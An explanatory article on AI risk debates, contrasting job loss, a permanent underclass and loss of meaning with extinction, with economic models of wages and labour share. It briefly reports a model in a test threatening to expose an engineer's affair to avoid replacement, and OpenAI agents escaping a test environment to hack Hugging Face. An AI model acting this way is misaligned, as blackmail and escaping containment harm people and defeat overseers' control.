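# AI and the public debate over job loss, a permanent underclass, loss of meaning and extinction

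## How jobs and extinction became rival ways of describing AI risk

The public debate over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is largely about two possibilities. The first is that AI upends the economy and ordinary people's place in it. The second is that AI kills everyone or takes control of the future away from humans. Many people fear both, including some who run the companies that build AI. But newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time, so people also argue over which deserves priority.

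The economic and social side of the debate covers three worries, called "disruption concerns" here. *Job displacement* means people losing work, or never getting hired, because AI does tasks that employers used to pay people to do. A *permanent underclass* would be a large group of people with no wealth and no labour anyone wants to buy, unable to improve their position because AI has removed work as a way to do so. *Loss of meaning* is the fear that people without work will lack purpose even if someone else pays their bills. The other side of the debate concerns *existential risk*, which is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. This includes a world in which people survive but never again decide anything important.

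| | Who suffers | How soon | Can people undo it? | Can people measure it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job displacement | Workers whose tasks AI can do, new entrants first | Within a few years, on the best-known forecast | Mostly, if new work or income arrives | Yes, from hiring, wages and unemployment |
| Permanent underclass | Everyone who lives by wages and owns little | Once AI can do nearly all paid work | Only if those at the bottom keep some power | In part, from wealth and mobility figures |
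| Loss of meaning | People who drew purpose from work, rich ones included | As work goes | Perhaps, as habits and cultures adapt | Poorly, from surveys |
| Existential risk | Everyone alive, and all who would have lived later | Estimates run from a few years to many decades | No | No; there are only personal estimates |

Whether people see job loss or extinction as the main danger of AI depends partly on which they hear about. Communication scholars use the term *agenda-setting* for the effect of news coverage on what people think about, as distinct from what they conclude. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw ran the classic test during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, and the answers closely matched the issues prominent in the news those voters received, though the match doesn't show which influenced the other.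 Issues also differ in *salience*, which is how much weight people give them when ranking priorities or voting. Someone can sincerely tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and still vote based on grocery prices.

### A misreading in the Senate and a one-sentence statement

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, had opened by saying that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the displacement of millions of workers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he then read Altman's own statement back to him, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal added that Altman "may have had in mind" AI's effect on employment.

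Altman was actually writing about human extinction. The line comes from his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which argued that a superhuman system could wipe people out without being evil. It could be indifferent to them and pursue some goal that needed the resources they were using, much as people who wash their hands bear the bacteria no ill will.

At the hearing, though, Altman answered about jobs. He said GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, was a tool "good at doing tasks, not jobs", and that it would automate some jobs away entirely but better ones would follow. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that he didn't think jobs were Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told them what was. Altman replied, without mentioning extinction, that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". *Some quotes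 from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* noted at the time that he had let the misreading stand.

Twitter users mocked Blumenthal, "quite reasonably" according to jesswhittles's essay *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, which misdates the hearing to July 2023. The mockery was a little unfair, because Blumenthal said "may" and the one person who could have corrected him with authority talked about employment instead. Still, the exchange gives a fair picture of the debate in the spring of 2023, when a senator who had prepared for a hearing on AI could read a sentence about the end of humanity and think it was about unemployment.

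That reading became much harder to sustain two weeks later, on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed.

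The organisers were open about wanting to change what people could talk about. In their preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reprinted, they wrote that it was difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that they hoped a short statement would "open up discussion". The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed this hope in terms of the "overton window", the range of opinions a person can hold in public without seeming a crank.

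The organisers also acknowledged other harms. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing, and the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks. The release does not mention unemployment, the nightmare Blumenthal had described.

### Amodei's forecast and the "permanent underclass"

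The best-known warning about jobs came from Amodei, who had also signed the extinction statement. In an interview in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May 2025, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. In the scenario Axios sketched, companies first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling the ones people leave, then hand existing work to AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision), and the public notices late. Besides lost pay, Amodei was concerned about democracy, which he argued rests on the average person having leverage through the economic value they create.

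The article also mentioned that Anthropic's newest model, in a test, had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Someone worried about losing control of AI might have made that the headline, but the article was about jobs and treated it as a passing irony.

Amodei's forecast gave figures and a deadline, so people could check it. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, published an essay finding no material rise in US unemployment from AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reported that the rate stood at 4.2% in June and that workers in jobs full of tasks that Anthropic's model Claude automates had fared no worse than others, though hiring of young people into such jobs had softened. Amodei's own position had shifted over the preceding months. In January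 2026 he warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very low-paid workers. In May he suggested that automating 90% of a job lets people do the remaining 10% on a far larger scale, and in June he argued again that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. The earliest date in his forecast has passed without the predicted rise in unemployment, but the forecast runs until May 2030, so it is unfulfilled but not yet shown to be wrong.

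City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* recalls that the word "underclass" once prompted scholarly articles and acts of Congress in American debates about poverty, and says its return in Silicon Valley is probably a coincidence. *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, by social-media analysts at Pulsar, says the phrase "permanent underclass" spread beyond technology circles when Kyle Chayka wrote about it in The New Yorker. Jasmine Sun's essay in The New York Times on 30 April 2026 spread it further. Sun wrote that most people Sun knew in the AI industry "think the median person is screwed", but conceded, in a passage reposted by CuencaHighLife, that most economists and AI experts do not expect the underclass scenario.

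Readers soon used the phrase in their own ways. Within days, the newsletter post *Frozen in Place* asked whether AI would accelerate a racial caste. By 4 December the phrase had reached Chinese business readers. 格隆 (2026), in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (roughly, "A terrifying concept is going round Silicon Valley"), explains it as the point at which AI fully replaces human labour and everyone's class position freezes, with the rich using superintelligence to earn money and the rest living on welfare. 格隆 also traces the term to factory workers whom automation left behind in the 1960s.

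In the summer of 2026, more than 200 experts, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", an open letter on job displacement organised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. They warned of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, and called for action on risks such as mass job displacement. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, covered the letter prominently and approvingly in *AISN #77*, so it evidently did not see the letter as competition.

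### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. (He posted around midnight, so some accounts give the 9th.) He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

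Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

McCrory could check Amodei's number against monthly labour statistics. Nobody has comparable data for Hubinger's, and until very late the world may look much the same whether he is right or wrong. Among people at the frontier companies, timing is no longer the main difference between the two fears. Coxon's date, the end of the decade, is within months of the latest date in Amodei's forecast, though people often speak of job loss as the near danger and extinction as the remote one.

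The thread spread further than any earlier warning. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026) put it at over 150 million views two days later, and noted that the singer Sheryl Crow had urged her followers to take Coxon seriously. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described it as dominating headlines and cable news. Garfinkle's *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (2026) reported that within days Altman had said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns, and Amodei had called for "pacing at the frontier". Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #81* (2026) described AI risk as soaring in "public salience", but this was a surge of attention, which can fade without changing anyone's priorities. Some critics replied that Coxon had offered no proof. Others, like Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, replied that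 the industry itself had imposed the extinction story.

Other resignations had passed almost unnoticed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggested that this one spread because a year of incidents and breakthroughs had made people more receptive to warnings. Forlini pointed to one incident in particular, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. She also suggested that growing worry about data centres and jobs had made the public readier to listen. If she is right, fear about jobs helped the extinction warning to spread rather than simply competing with it. But these explanations are guesses made that week, without data on who shared the thread or why.

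Some politicians had begun to warn about both job loss and extinction. *The rise of AI populism* (2026), a September column in The Mining Journal, described Senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon as joint keynote speakers at a Washington conference against AI's risks to jobs and the human species. A year earlier, Bannon had spoken to Axios about entry-level jobs.

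### The positions and where they part

Six positions have come out of this history. Some critics make the *crowding-out claim*, that attention to extinction reduces the attention or effort given to the disruption concerns. Others treat the underclass as the central danger, because once labour is worth nothing, people who own little have no way to rise and little bargaining power. A third group worries about a world in which everyone could be fed but no one's work is needed. Those who put extinction first answer that it can't be repaired afterwards, and they point to its *neglectedness*, or how little effort it receives relative to its size. Writers such as jesswhittles doubt that these are two separate problems, since if AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, they could lose control of their future step by step, a process known as *gradual disempowerment*. Sceptics think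 both fears go well beyond the evidence.

Part of this disagreement is about values, so surveys and payroll data will not settle it. The rest depends on facts that people can look up or test: whether jobs are disappearing, which risks the news covers, what the public fears, whether people who become more afraid of extinction think less about work, and which risks have received laws and funding.

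## The case that talk of extinction crowds out job loss and inequality

Two months after Coxon's resignation, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school told Axios that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that a thousand other things were "already going to happen", and he named jobs first (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He wanted governments to encourage augmentation, where AI helps a worker do more, over automation, where it does the work instead. He argued that if the panic about AI settles on the idea that it will kill everyone, people won't be able to talk about anything else.

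Mollick worries that companies are working out now how to use AI, and that hardly anyone is pressing them to use it in ways that keep workers useful. He wasn't predicting mass unemployment. He said that jobs tend to evolve, and that most chief executives he talks to know they don't want pure automation.

### Which harms the critics have in mind

Other well-known critics of extinction talk are concerned about different harms. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, thinks the warnings have mainly helped the leading AI companies. Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a decade of "Doomer" talk had made them wealthier and more powerful, and that venture capitalists invested billions more at each new alarm. He estimated that the people raising the alarm had attracted perhaps a billion dollars, and said that none of the safety work they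 sponsored had produced a working solution to the core problem.

Six weeks later, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) listed the present harms as deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance, the taking of artists' and writers' work, and a wave of hacking. He also included employment, but said the effects had "mercifully" been more modest than some people expected. In a Fortune article covered by Futurism, he argued that AI isn't coming for anyone's job any time soon. His priorities were similar in June 2023, when a news agency report, Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, gave his main short-term worry as elections won by whoever spreads disinformation best. He therefore offers little support to anyone whose main fear is unemployment, because he thinks people exaggerate that threat as well as extinction.

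In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) named four problems that extinction talk leaves out, though job loss was not among them: fraud, AI-generated child abuse imagery, breach of artists' copyright and the use of deepfakes to subvert democracy. He also argued that doom stories misplace responsibility. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, many reports said it had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. On her account the problem was the company's poor security, which is much more ordinary and which regulators know how to handle. In Prospect that October, Ball complained that interviewers treated people who build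 AI as authorities on what it will do to the world.

Other critics name even more varied harms. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, puts the economy first, warning that people who blindly believe the extinction warnings will miss economic or societal destabilisation as AI changes how people work. The problems that Fox News columnist David Marcus (2026) has in mind in *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems* are social media addiction, algorithmic bias and reform of Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, Adam Becker contends in his book *More Everything Forever* that billionaires' science-fiction futures divert attention from global warming, massive inequality and the threat of nuclear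 war. But his criticism covers all such futures, including the utopian ones.

The history of the argument helps explain why jobs are so often missing from it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Some of the objections came from researchers in AI ethics, who study the harms of systems already in use, such as the bias chatbots pick up from their training data. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that sent racist abuse to people talking to it on social media in 2016. Two of the field's most prominent researchers were the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. In a tweet quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting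 "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues wrote a reply to the pause letter that mentioned companies exploiting workers to build AI, but not replacing them with it. *AI Risks* (2023), which called the doomsayers "the loudest perspective", treated people who talked about ethics and people who talked about economics as separate camps.

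People who say that extinction distracts from "real" harms don't all mean the same harms. Mollick and Albergotti mean, at least in part, AI's effect on work. Most of the others would be satisfied if the public turned from extinction to deepfakes, which wouldn't help someone who can't find a first job.

### Attention, effort and company interest

Critics also tend to treat three claims as one, though each could be true without the others. The claims are that talk of extinction takes up public attention, that it takes up experts' effort and money, and that it benefits AI companies by drawing attention away from harms they are causing now.

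The claim about attention requires evidence that job loss gets less coverage than it otherwise would have, not just that extinction gets a lot. That depends on whether the total attention paid to AI is fixed, and in September 2026 it plainly wasn't. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "esoteric debate" suddenly reaching lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. If most of those people had previously been thinking about AI and unemployment, job loss lost attention, but if they had been thinking about something else, it lost none and may have gained an audience.

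A lull in talk of extinction before that surge offers a rough check. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced a podcast episode by saying that people had collectively moved on from the end of the world. Amodei's jobs forecast had made news the previous May, and Sun's essay on the underclass appeared a month after the podcast. As Mollick would expect, jobs got attention once talk of extinction died down. But AI was also getting much better at office work over the same period, which would have drawn attention to jobs anyway. Better evidence would come from counting stories on both subjects before and after a sudden shock like Coxon's thread, or from survey experiments that have some people read about extinction and then ask how much they worry about work.

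Supporting the claim about effort takes different evidence, showing that the people and money now going to extinction would otherwise go to job loss. Marcus's billion dollars doesn't show this, because donors who gave it out of fear of extinction might otherwise give it to malaria prevention or keep it. Researchers can't easily switch subjects either, since someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks has no special skill in designing unemployment insurance. The claim is more plausible for legislators and their staff, who have limited hours for AI and could spend them on either subject. A jobs bill that stalled because the committee was busy with catastrophic risk would be evidence of crowding out.

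The third claim, about company interest, has a cynical form and a milder one. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that executives market faulty, unreliable products as "superintelligent" while lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. The milder form makes no accusation about motive. Ball cited Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that existential warnings may create a convenient smokescreen "whether intentionally or not".

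The cynical form of the argument needs evidence that executives intend to distract people, such as internal documents or a pattern of raising extinction whenever someone asks about present harms. There is little such evidence in Coxon's case. Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and both Ball and Marcus, who disagree with him about the danger, accept that people at these companies believe what they are saying. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, noticed mostly left-leaning critics reflexively dismissing the warnings as scare tactics, and was somewhat sympathetic but thought the response came too easily. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Blumenthal read Altman a sentence about extinction and Altman talked about jobs, which is the opposite of what an executive would do to distract from unemployment.

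The milder form needs evidence that investment rises or enforcement weakens after extinction warnings by more than the technology's own progress would explain. Marcus asserts the link with investment, but investment in AI was also rising for other reasons, including growing sales. Some sceptics think companies profit from fear of every kind, including fear of job loss. Even if Gebru is right about liability, her argument works much better for some harms than for others. Fraud, discrimination and copyright infringement are already illegal, so a company that escapes existing law escapes responsibility for them. But it is generally lawful for an employer to replace a worker with software, so enforcing existing law would not affect most job displacement.

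### A version from inside AI safety

Some people who work on catastrophic risk make a related complaint about their own field. An essay posted on two forums popular with AI safety researchers argues that the field spends far too little time on falling employment. Its author personally estimates a 30 to 50% chance of sustained unemployment of about 20% or more within 20 years. The author considers an acute catastrophe that kills hundreds of thousands or millions of people roughly a tenth as likely, and extinction roughly a tenth as likely as that catastrophe, or around 0.3 to 0.5%.

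Part of this ranking is true by definition. Extinction can't be more likely than catastrophes in general, because anything that kills everyone also kills millions. The claim that mass job displacement is much more likely than catastrophe does need evidence, and the author admits that the evidence is thin because nobody knows how many new jobs AI will create.

The author also argues that unemployment is deadlier than it looks, relying on Harvey Brenner, who told a congressional committee in 1979 that a one-point rise in unemployment increased US deaths by about 2%. The author extrapolates from Brenner's research to more than 100 million deaths if global unemployment stayed above 30% for more than a few years. I would not put much weight on that number, because it has little other support.

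The economist Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that US death rates tended to fall when unemployment rose, the opposite of Brenner's result. Nobody has observed 30% unemployment worldwide.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many people in AI safety choose what to work on with a test from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The test has three parts. *Importance* is how much good it would do to solve the problem. *Tractability* is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. *Neglectedness* is how little effort the problem receives already. In its more exact form, the test multiplies three ratios:

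good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good that one more dollar does. Neglectedness matters because the same dollar is a larger percentage increase for a small field. An extra $1 million raises the budget of a $10 million field by 10%, but that of a $10 billion field by only 0.01%. Because the test is about the next dollar or hour, even an enormous problem can be a poor place to spend it.

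Job loss rates highly on importance if the essay's figure of 20% unemployment is even roughly right, but less highly if Mollick is right that most jobs will evolve.

The tractability of these problems is mixed. Governments have long experience of paying benefits and retraining people, though mostly for workers who could expect to find another job. The essay suggests narrowing the gap between taxes on labour and taxes on capital, so that companies have less reason to replace people with machines. It puts the US rates at roughly 25 to 33% for labour and 5 to 10% for capital. Mollick's idea of encouraging augmentation is attractive but harder to turn into a rule, because the same software can help one worker and make another unnecessary. One reader of the essay objected that if AI makes the economy bigger, the only possible problem is bad politics. That may be true, but bad politics is hard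 to fix with an extra million dollars.

Whether job loss is neglected depends on whose effort one counts. The essay's author complains that AI safety forums carry only a few good posts on the subject each year. But the test for neglectedness covers everyone's effort, and labour economists, finance ministries, trade unions and the International Monetary Fund all work on employment. Another reader, who had measured occupations' *exposure* (a score for how many of their tasks AI could do or is already used for), replied that such work was largely done already and that much of it, including their own, duplicated other people's. The same reader thought the harder problem was how to reorganise society if work stops being central to it. Planning for that is probably neglected, even though unemployment in general isn't.

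### Whether the likelier danger should come first

The obvious objection to the essay's ranking is that priorities depend on severity as well as likelihood. People insure their houses against fire although a leaking tap is far more likely. The author recognizes this and compares a 50% chance of 50 million deaths from unemployment with a 0.5% chance of 5 billion deaths from extinction risk. Both come to 25 million expected deaths, so even the author's figures make unemployment only equally serious. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of 5 billion deaths gives 500 million expected deaths, far more than unemployment. People who put extinction first would add that the calculation leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

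The essay's better argument is that severe unemployment could weaken the institutions that would have to deal with a dangerous AI. This argument doesn't depend on comparing death tolls. Governments facing unrest and a collapse in tax revenue would have less money for safety research and less capacity to respond in an emergency, and a few companies might become too powerful to restrain. On this view, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to care about jobs. Garrison Lovely goes further in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), counting extreme labour market disruption among AI's existential risks.

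The argument is plausible, but mass unemployment doesn't always weaken governments. During the Depression of the 1930s, it helped destroy German democracy, but in the United States it led to Social Security and a much stronger federal government. Angry, unemployed voters might also be the most willing to support strict limits on AI. And if AI becomes dangerous before it has put many people out of work, protecting jobs will not have prepared anyone for that danger.

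## The argument that AI will create a permanent underclass

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought the word "underclass" into American debate in 1963, in *Challenge to Affluence*, as a name for people whom technological change was making unemployable. By the 1980s the word had a narrower and more hostile meaning. Isabel Sawhill, introducing a 1989 issue of The Public Interest on the underclass, listed its hallmarks as violent crime, drug abuse, teenage pregnancy, illiteracy and joblessness. According to City Journal, which quotes her, she meant people who lived on welfare although they could work. Writers disagreed about the cause. Charles Murray's *Losing Ground* (1984) blamed welfare, while the sociologist William Julius Wilson's *The Truly Disadvantaged* (1987) put more weight on the loss of factory jobs from inner cities.

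Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay also traces the word "underclass" to automation in the 1960s, an origin that City Journal doubts. Myrdal's book suggests that Sun is roughly right, though most Americans probably learned the word later, from the debate over welfare.

The underclass of the 1980s was a minority in a country where most adults worked, and its members could leave it by getting a job. An underclass created by AI would include nearly everyone who lives on wages, and there would be no jobs for them to get.

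### What people in the industry mean by it

Technology workers were using the phrase "permanent underclass" in emails and group chats during 2025, before Kyle Chayka's New Yorker essay. According to Pulsar, Chayka traced much of the reasoning to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned investor, who had predicted that AI models would soon do the work of AI researchers. Aschenbrenner seems never to have used the phrase in public. The idea owes something to Marx, since it centers on who owns the machines, but the people who repeat it mostly want to become owners before it is too late. Some founders work from nine to nine, six days a week, for that reason. By June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren was promising to prevent a permanent underclass, and others were applying the phrase to anyone who had failed to get a cheap mortgage before 2022.

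Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, reported that people in the industry were gloomier in private than on the record, and that some became optimistic once the recording started. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder, said his friends thought this year might be a person's last chance to take part in innovation. A researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies said some colleagues worried about inequality because they cared about people, and others because an insurrection would be bad for business. An OpenAI employee said Chris Lehane, the lobbyist who shaped the company's economic message, would not release work on a problem until the company had a solution. Lehane told Sun he wanted research that informed policy, not "niche" academic work.

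The gap between what these people say in private and in public is good evidence that they are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. They know how fast the models are improving, but whether ordinary people end up poor also depends on prices, ownership and taxes, which engineers have no special knowledge of. The economists in Sun's essay disagree with one another. Anton Korinek thinks no job is safe in the long run, while David Autor expects new industries to appear, as they have before.

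Dario Amodei uses the word "underclass" differently. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, so that a model first codes like a mediocre programmer and later like a very strong one. Earlier machines displaced people with a particular skill, who could learn another. AI might displace people with lower intellectual ability, which retraining can't do much about, and he fears these people could form an underclass. A brilliant engineer who owns no shares would be safe from this for some time, but would already be at risk in the version that circulates in San Francisco, which divides people by whether they own capital. Amodei expects that AI will eventually do everything and that ability will then protect nobody.

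Experiments with AI tools seem to contradict him. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026) describes a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. An AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by about 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience matched colleagues with six. In another experiment, access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers.

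But as Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, these experiments mostly study AI helping a worker and provide less evidence about AI replacing one. An assistant that brings a novice up to a veteran's standard is good for the novice as long as the company still needs a person to do the job. Once the assistant can handle the call alone, the novice will probably be the first to lose their job. So the experiments count against Amodei's argument only while AI remains an assistant.

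### Four claims in one

The underclass argument consists of four claims: workers' share of national income will fall, their wages will buy less, people's positions in the wealth distribution will become fixed, and politics will not correct any of this. Each claim can be true without the next, but people often give evidence for a falling share and then talk as if they had shown all four.

### A smaller share of a larger income

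The *labour share* is the fraction of national income that goes to workers and not to owners of capital. A standard formula from economics shows how it can collapse while wages rise:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, including AI) and L is labour. a sets how much weight capital has in production, and r sets how easily capital can replace labour. At r = 1 the two are perfect substitutes. Below zero they are complements, more like left and right shoes, so having many more of one without the other is not much use. Zero is the dividing line, where the labour share stays constant however much capital there is.

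If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output. In this formula, the wage is (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1−r).

If a = 0.4, r = 0.5 and L = 1, then with one unit of capital, output is 1 and the wage is 0.6, so workers receive 60% of income. If capital grows to 100 units, its square root is 10, so output is (0.4 × 10 + 0.6)² = 4.6² = 21.16, and the wage is 0.6 × 4.6 = 2.76. Workers earn more than four times as much as before, but their share of income falls to 2.76 ÷ 21.16, or about 13%. The table compares this with a case where capital and labour are complements.

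| Capital | Wage (r = 0.5, substitutes) | Labour share (r = 0.5) | Wage (r = −1, complements) | Labour share (r = −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.60 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 32% | 1.46 | 94% |
| 100 | 2.76 | 13% | 1.64 | 99% |

Workers end up with a higher wage in the economy where their share of income collapses. People who care only about what people can afford should therefore prefer that economy, but this doesn't follow for those who also care about how much power the owners have.

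Most evidence suggests that the economy has so far been closer to the right-hand side of the table, where capital does not easily replace labour. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong support for this view in the United States. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they argue that sufficiently advanced AI and robots would change this, because adding machines would no longer require more workers.

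State of AI's *Anthropic Modeled the Future AI Economy* (2026) describes a forecast by Anthropic's own economists. In their model's most aggressive scenario, US output in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI. Workers on average take home about the same pay, which is a much smaller share of that output. But in every scenario the company ran, electricians gain and office workers lose.

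### What would make wages fall

Adding capital can't lower the wage in a model like this one, because each worker has more equipment to work with. But wages can fall if the technology changes so that labour matters less. Suppose the economy keeps its 100 units of capital, but AI takes over so many tasks that capital's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.9. Output rises nearly fourfold to 82.8, while the wage falls by two-thirds, from 2.76 to 0.91.

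The worst case for workers is that AI can do a person's whole job equally well. No employer will then pay a person more than it costs to run the AI. If AI can do an hour of an accountant's work for $40, the accountant can earn at most $40 an hour, and that limit falls to $2 if the cost of the AI does. Education and hard work don't raise the limit, and skill raises it only if the person is better than the AI.

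The accountant's standard of living then depends on how much $2 buys. If AI made everything 95% cheaper, the accountant would be no worse off. Software and legal advice might well become that cheap, but housing needs land, and food needs land and energy, which AI companies and robot factories will also need. A worker in this position could get excellent medical advice almost free and still be unable to pay the rent.

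Between these cases, much depends on how customers respond to lower prices. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* describes how machines that replace workers push pay down but also make production cheaper, which lowers prices. If customers then buy enough more, companies may hire more people even though each unit takes less labour. Workers who can easily change occupations also have alternatives when their own trade shrinks. Amodei replies that AI will be good at the neighbouring occupations too. Finance, consulting and law recruit beginners with similar general abilities, so a technology that disrupts all three at once removes the jobs these workers would usually move to.

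### Comparative advantage and the living wage

City Journal argues that people's wants are infinite, so when machines take over one kind of work, there will always be other work for people to do. Economists usually support this claim with *comparative advantage*, the principle that a party that is worse than others at everything can still gain by specialising in what it is least bad at and trading.

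Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or give 10 music lessons in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or give one lesson. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to give one lesson it could draft 10 contracts, while the person could draft only one. If they trade five contracts for each lesson, both gain. The person has a job teaching and gets five contracts for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI's owner gives up five contracts for a lesson instead of 10.

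This works because the AI's time is scarce. Suppose instead that anyone can rent as many AI systems as they like for $10 an hour. At ten lessons an hour, each lesson costs $1, and a human teacher can't charge more than that. The person still has a comparative advantage in teaching, which pays $1 an hour, while drafting contracts pays 10 cents. But $1 an hour is the best wage available, and nobody can live on it.

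Even this job may not exist. If hiring, insuring and supervising a person costs an employer $1.50 an hour, the employer would lose money on someone who worked for nothing. Amodei similarly argues that when AI is thousands of times more productive than people, tiny transaction costs can make trading with people not worthwhile.

The principle therefore shows that people could gain from some trade, if trading costs are low enough, but not how much they would earn. That depends on what the AI's time is worth. If a shortage of chips or electricity pushed the rent up to $500 an hour, a machine-made lesson would cost $50 and the human teacher could make a decent living. City Journal's point about infinite wants has a similar gap, because endless demand for goods and services guarantees endless demand for labour only if there are things that machines can't supply more cheaply.

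There may be some jobs for which people won't accept a machine as a substitute. If parents insist on a human teacher, for example, the price of a machine's lessons doesn't limit what the teacher can earn. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Sun that society could choose to have many more people in teaching and nursing, and pay them far better. Amodei is doubtful, noting that many people already find AI easier to talk to than a therapist. To prevent a permanent underclass, the preference for humans would also have to be strong enough to keep nearly everyone employed.

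### How positions could freeze

Low wages alone don't make an underclass permanent, because poor people have risen by earning, saving, getting an education or starting a business. All of these involve selling some kind of labour. The argument that the underclass will become permanent is that poor people could no longer rise in these ways if AI did that labour too, including the entrepreneur's.

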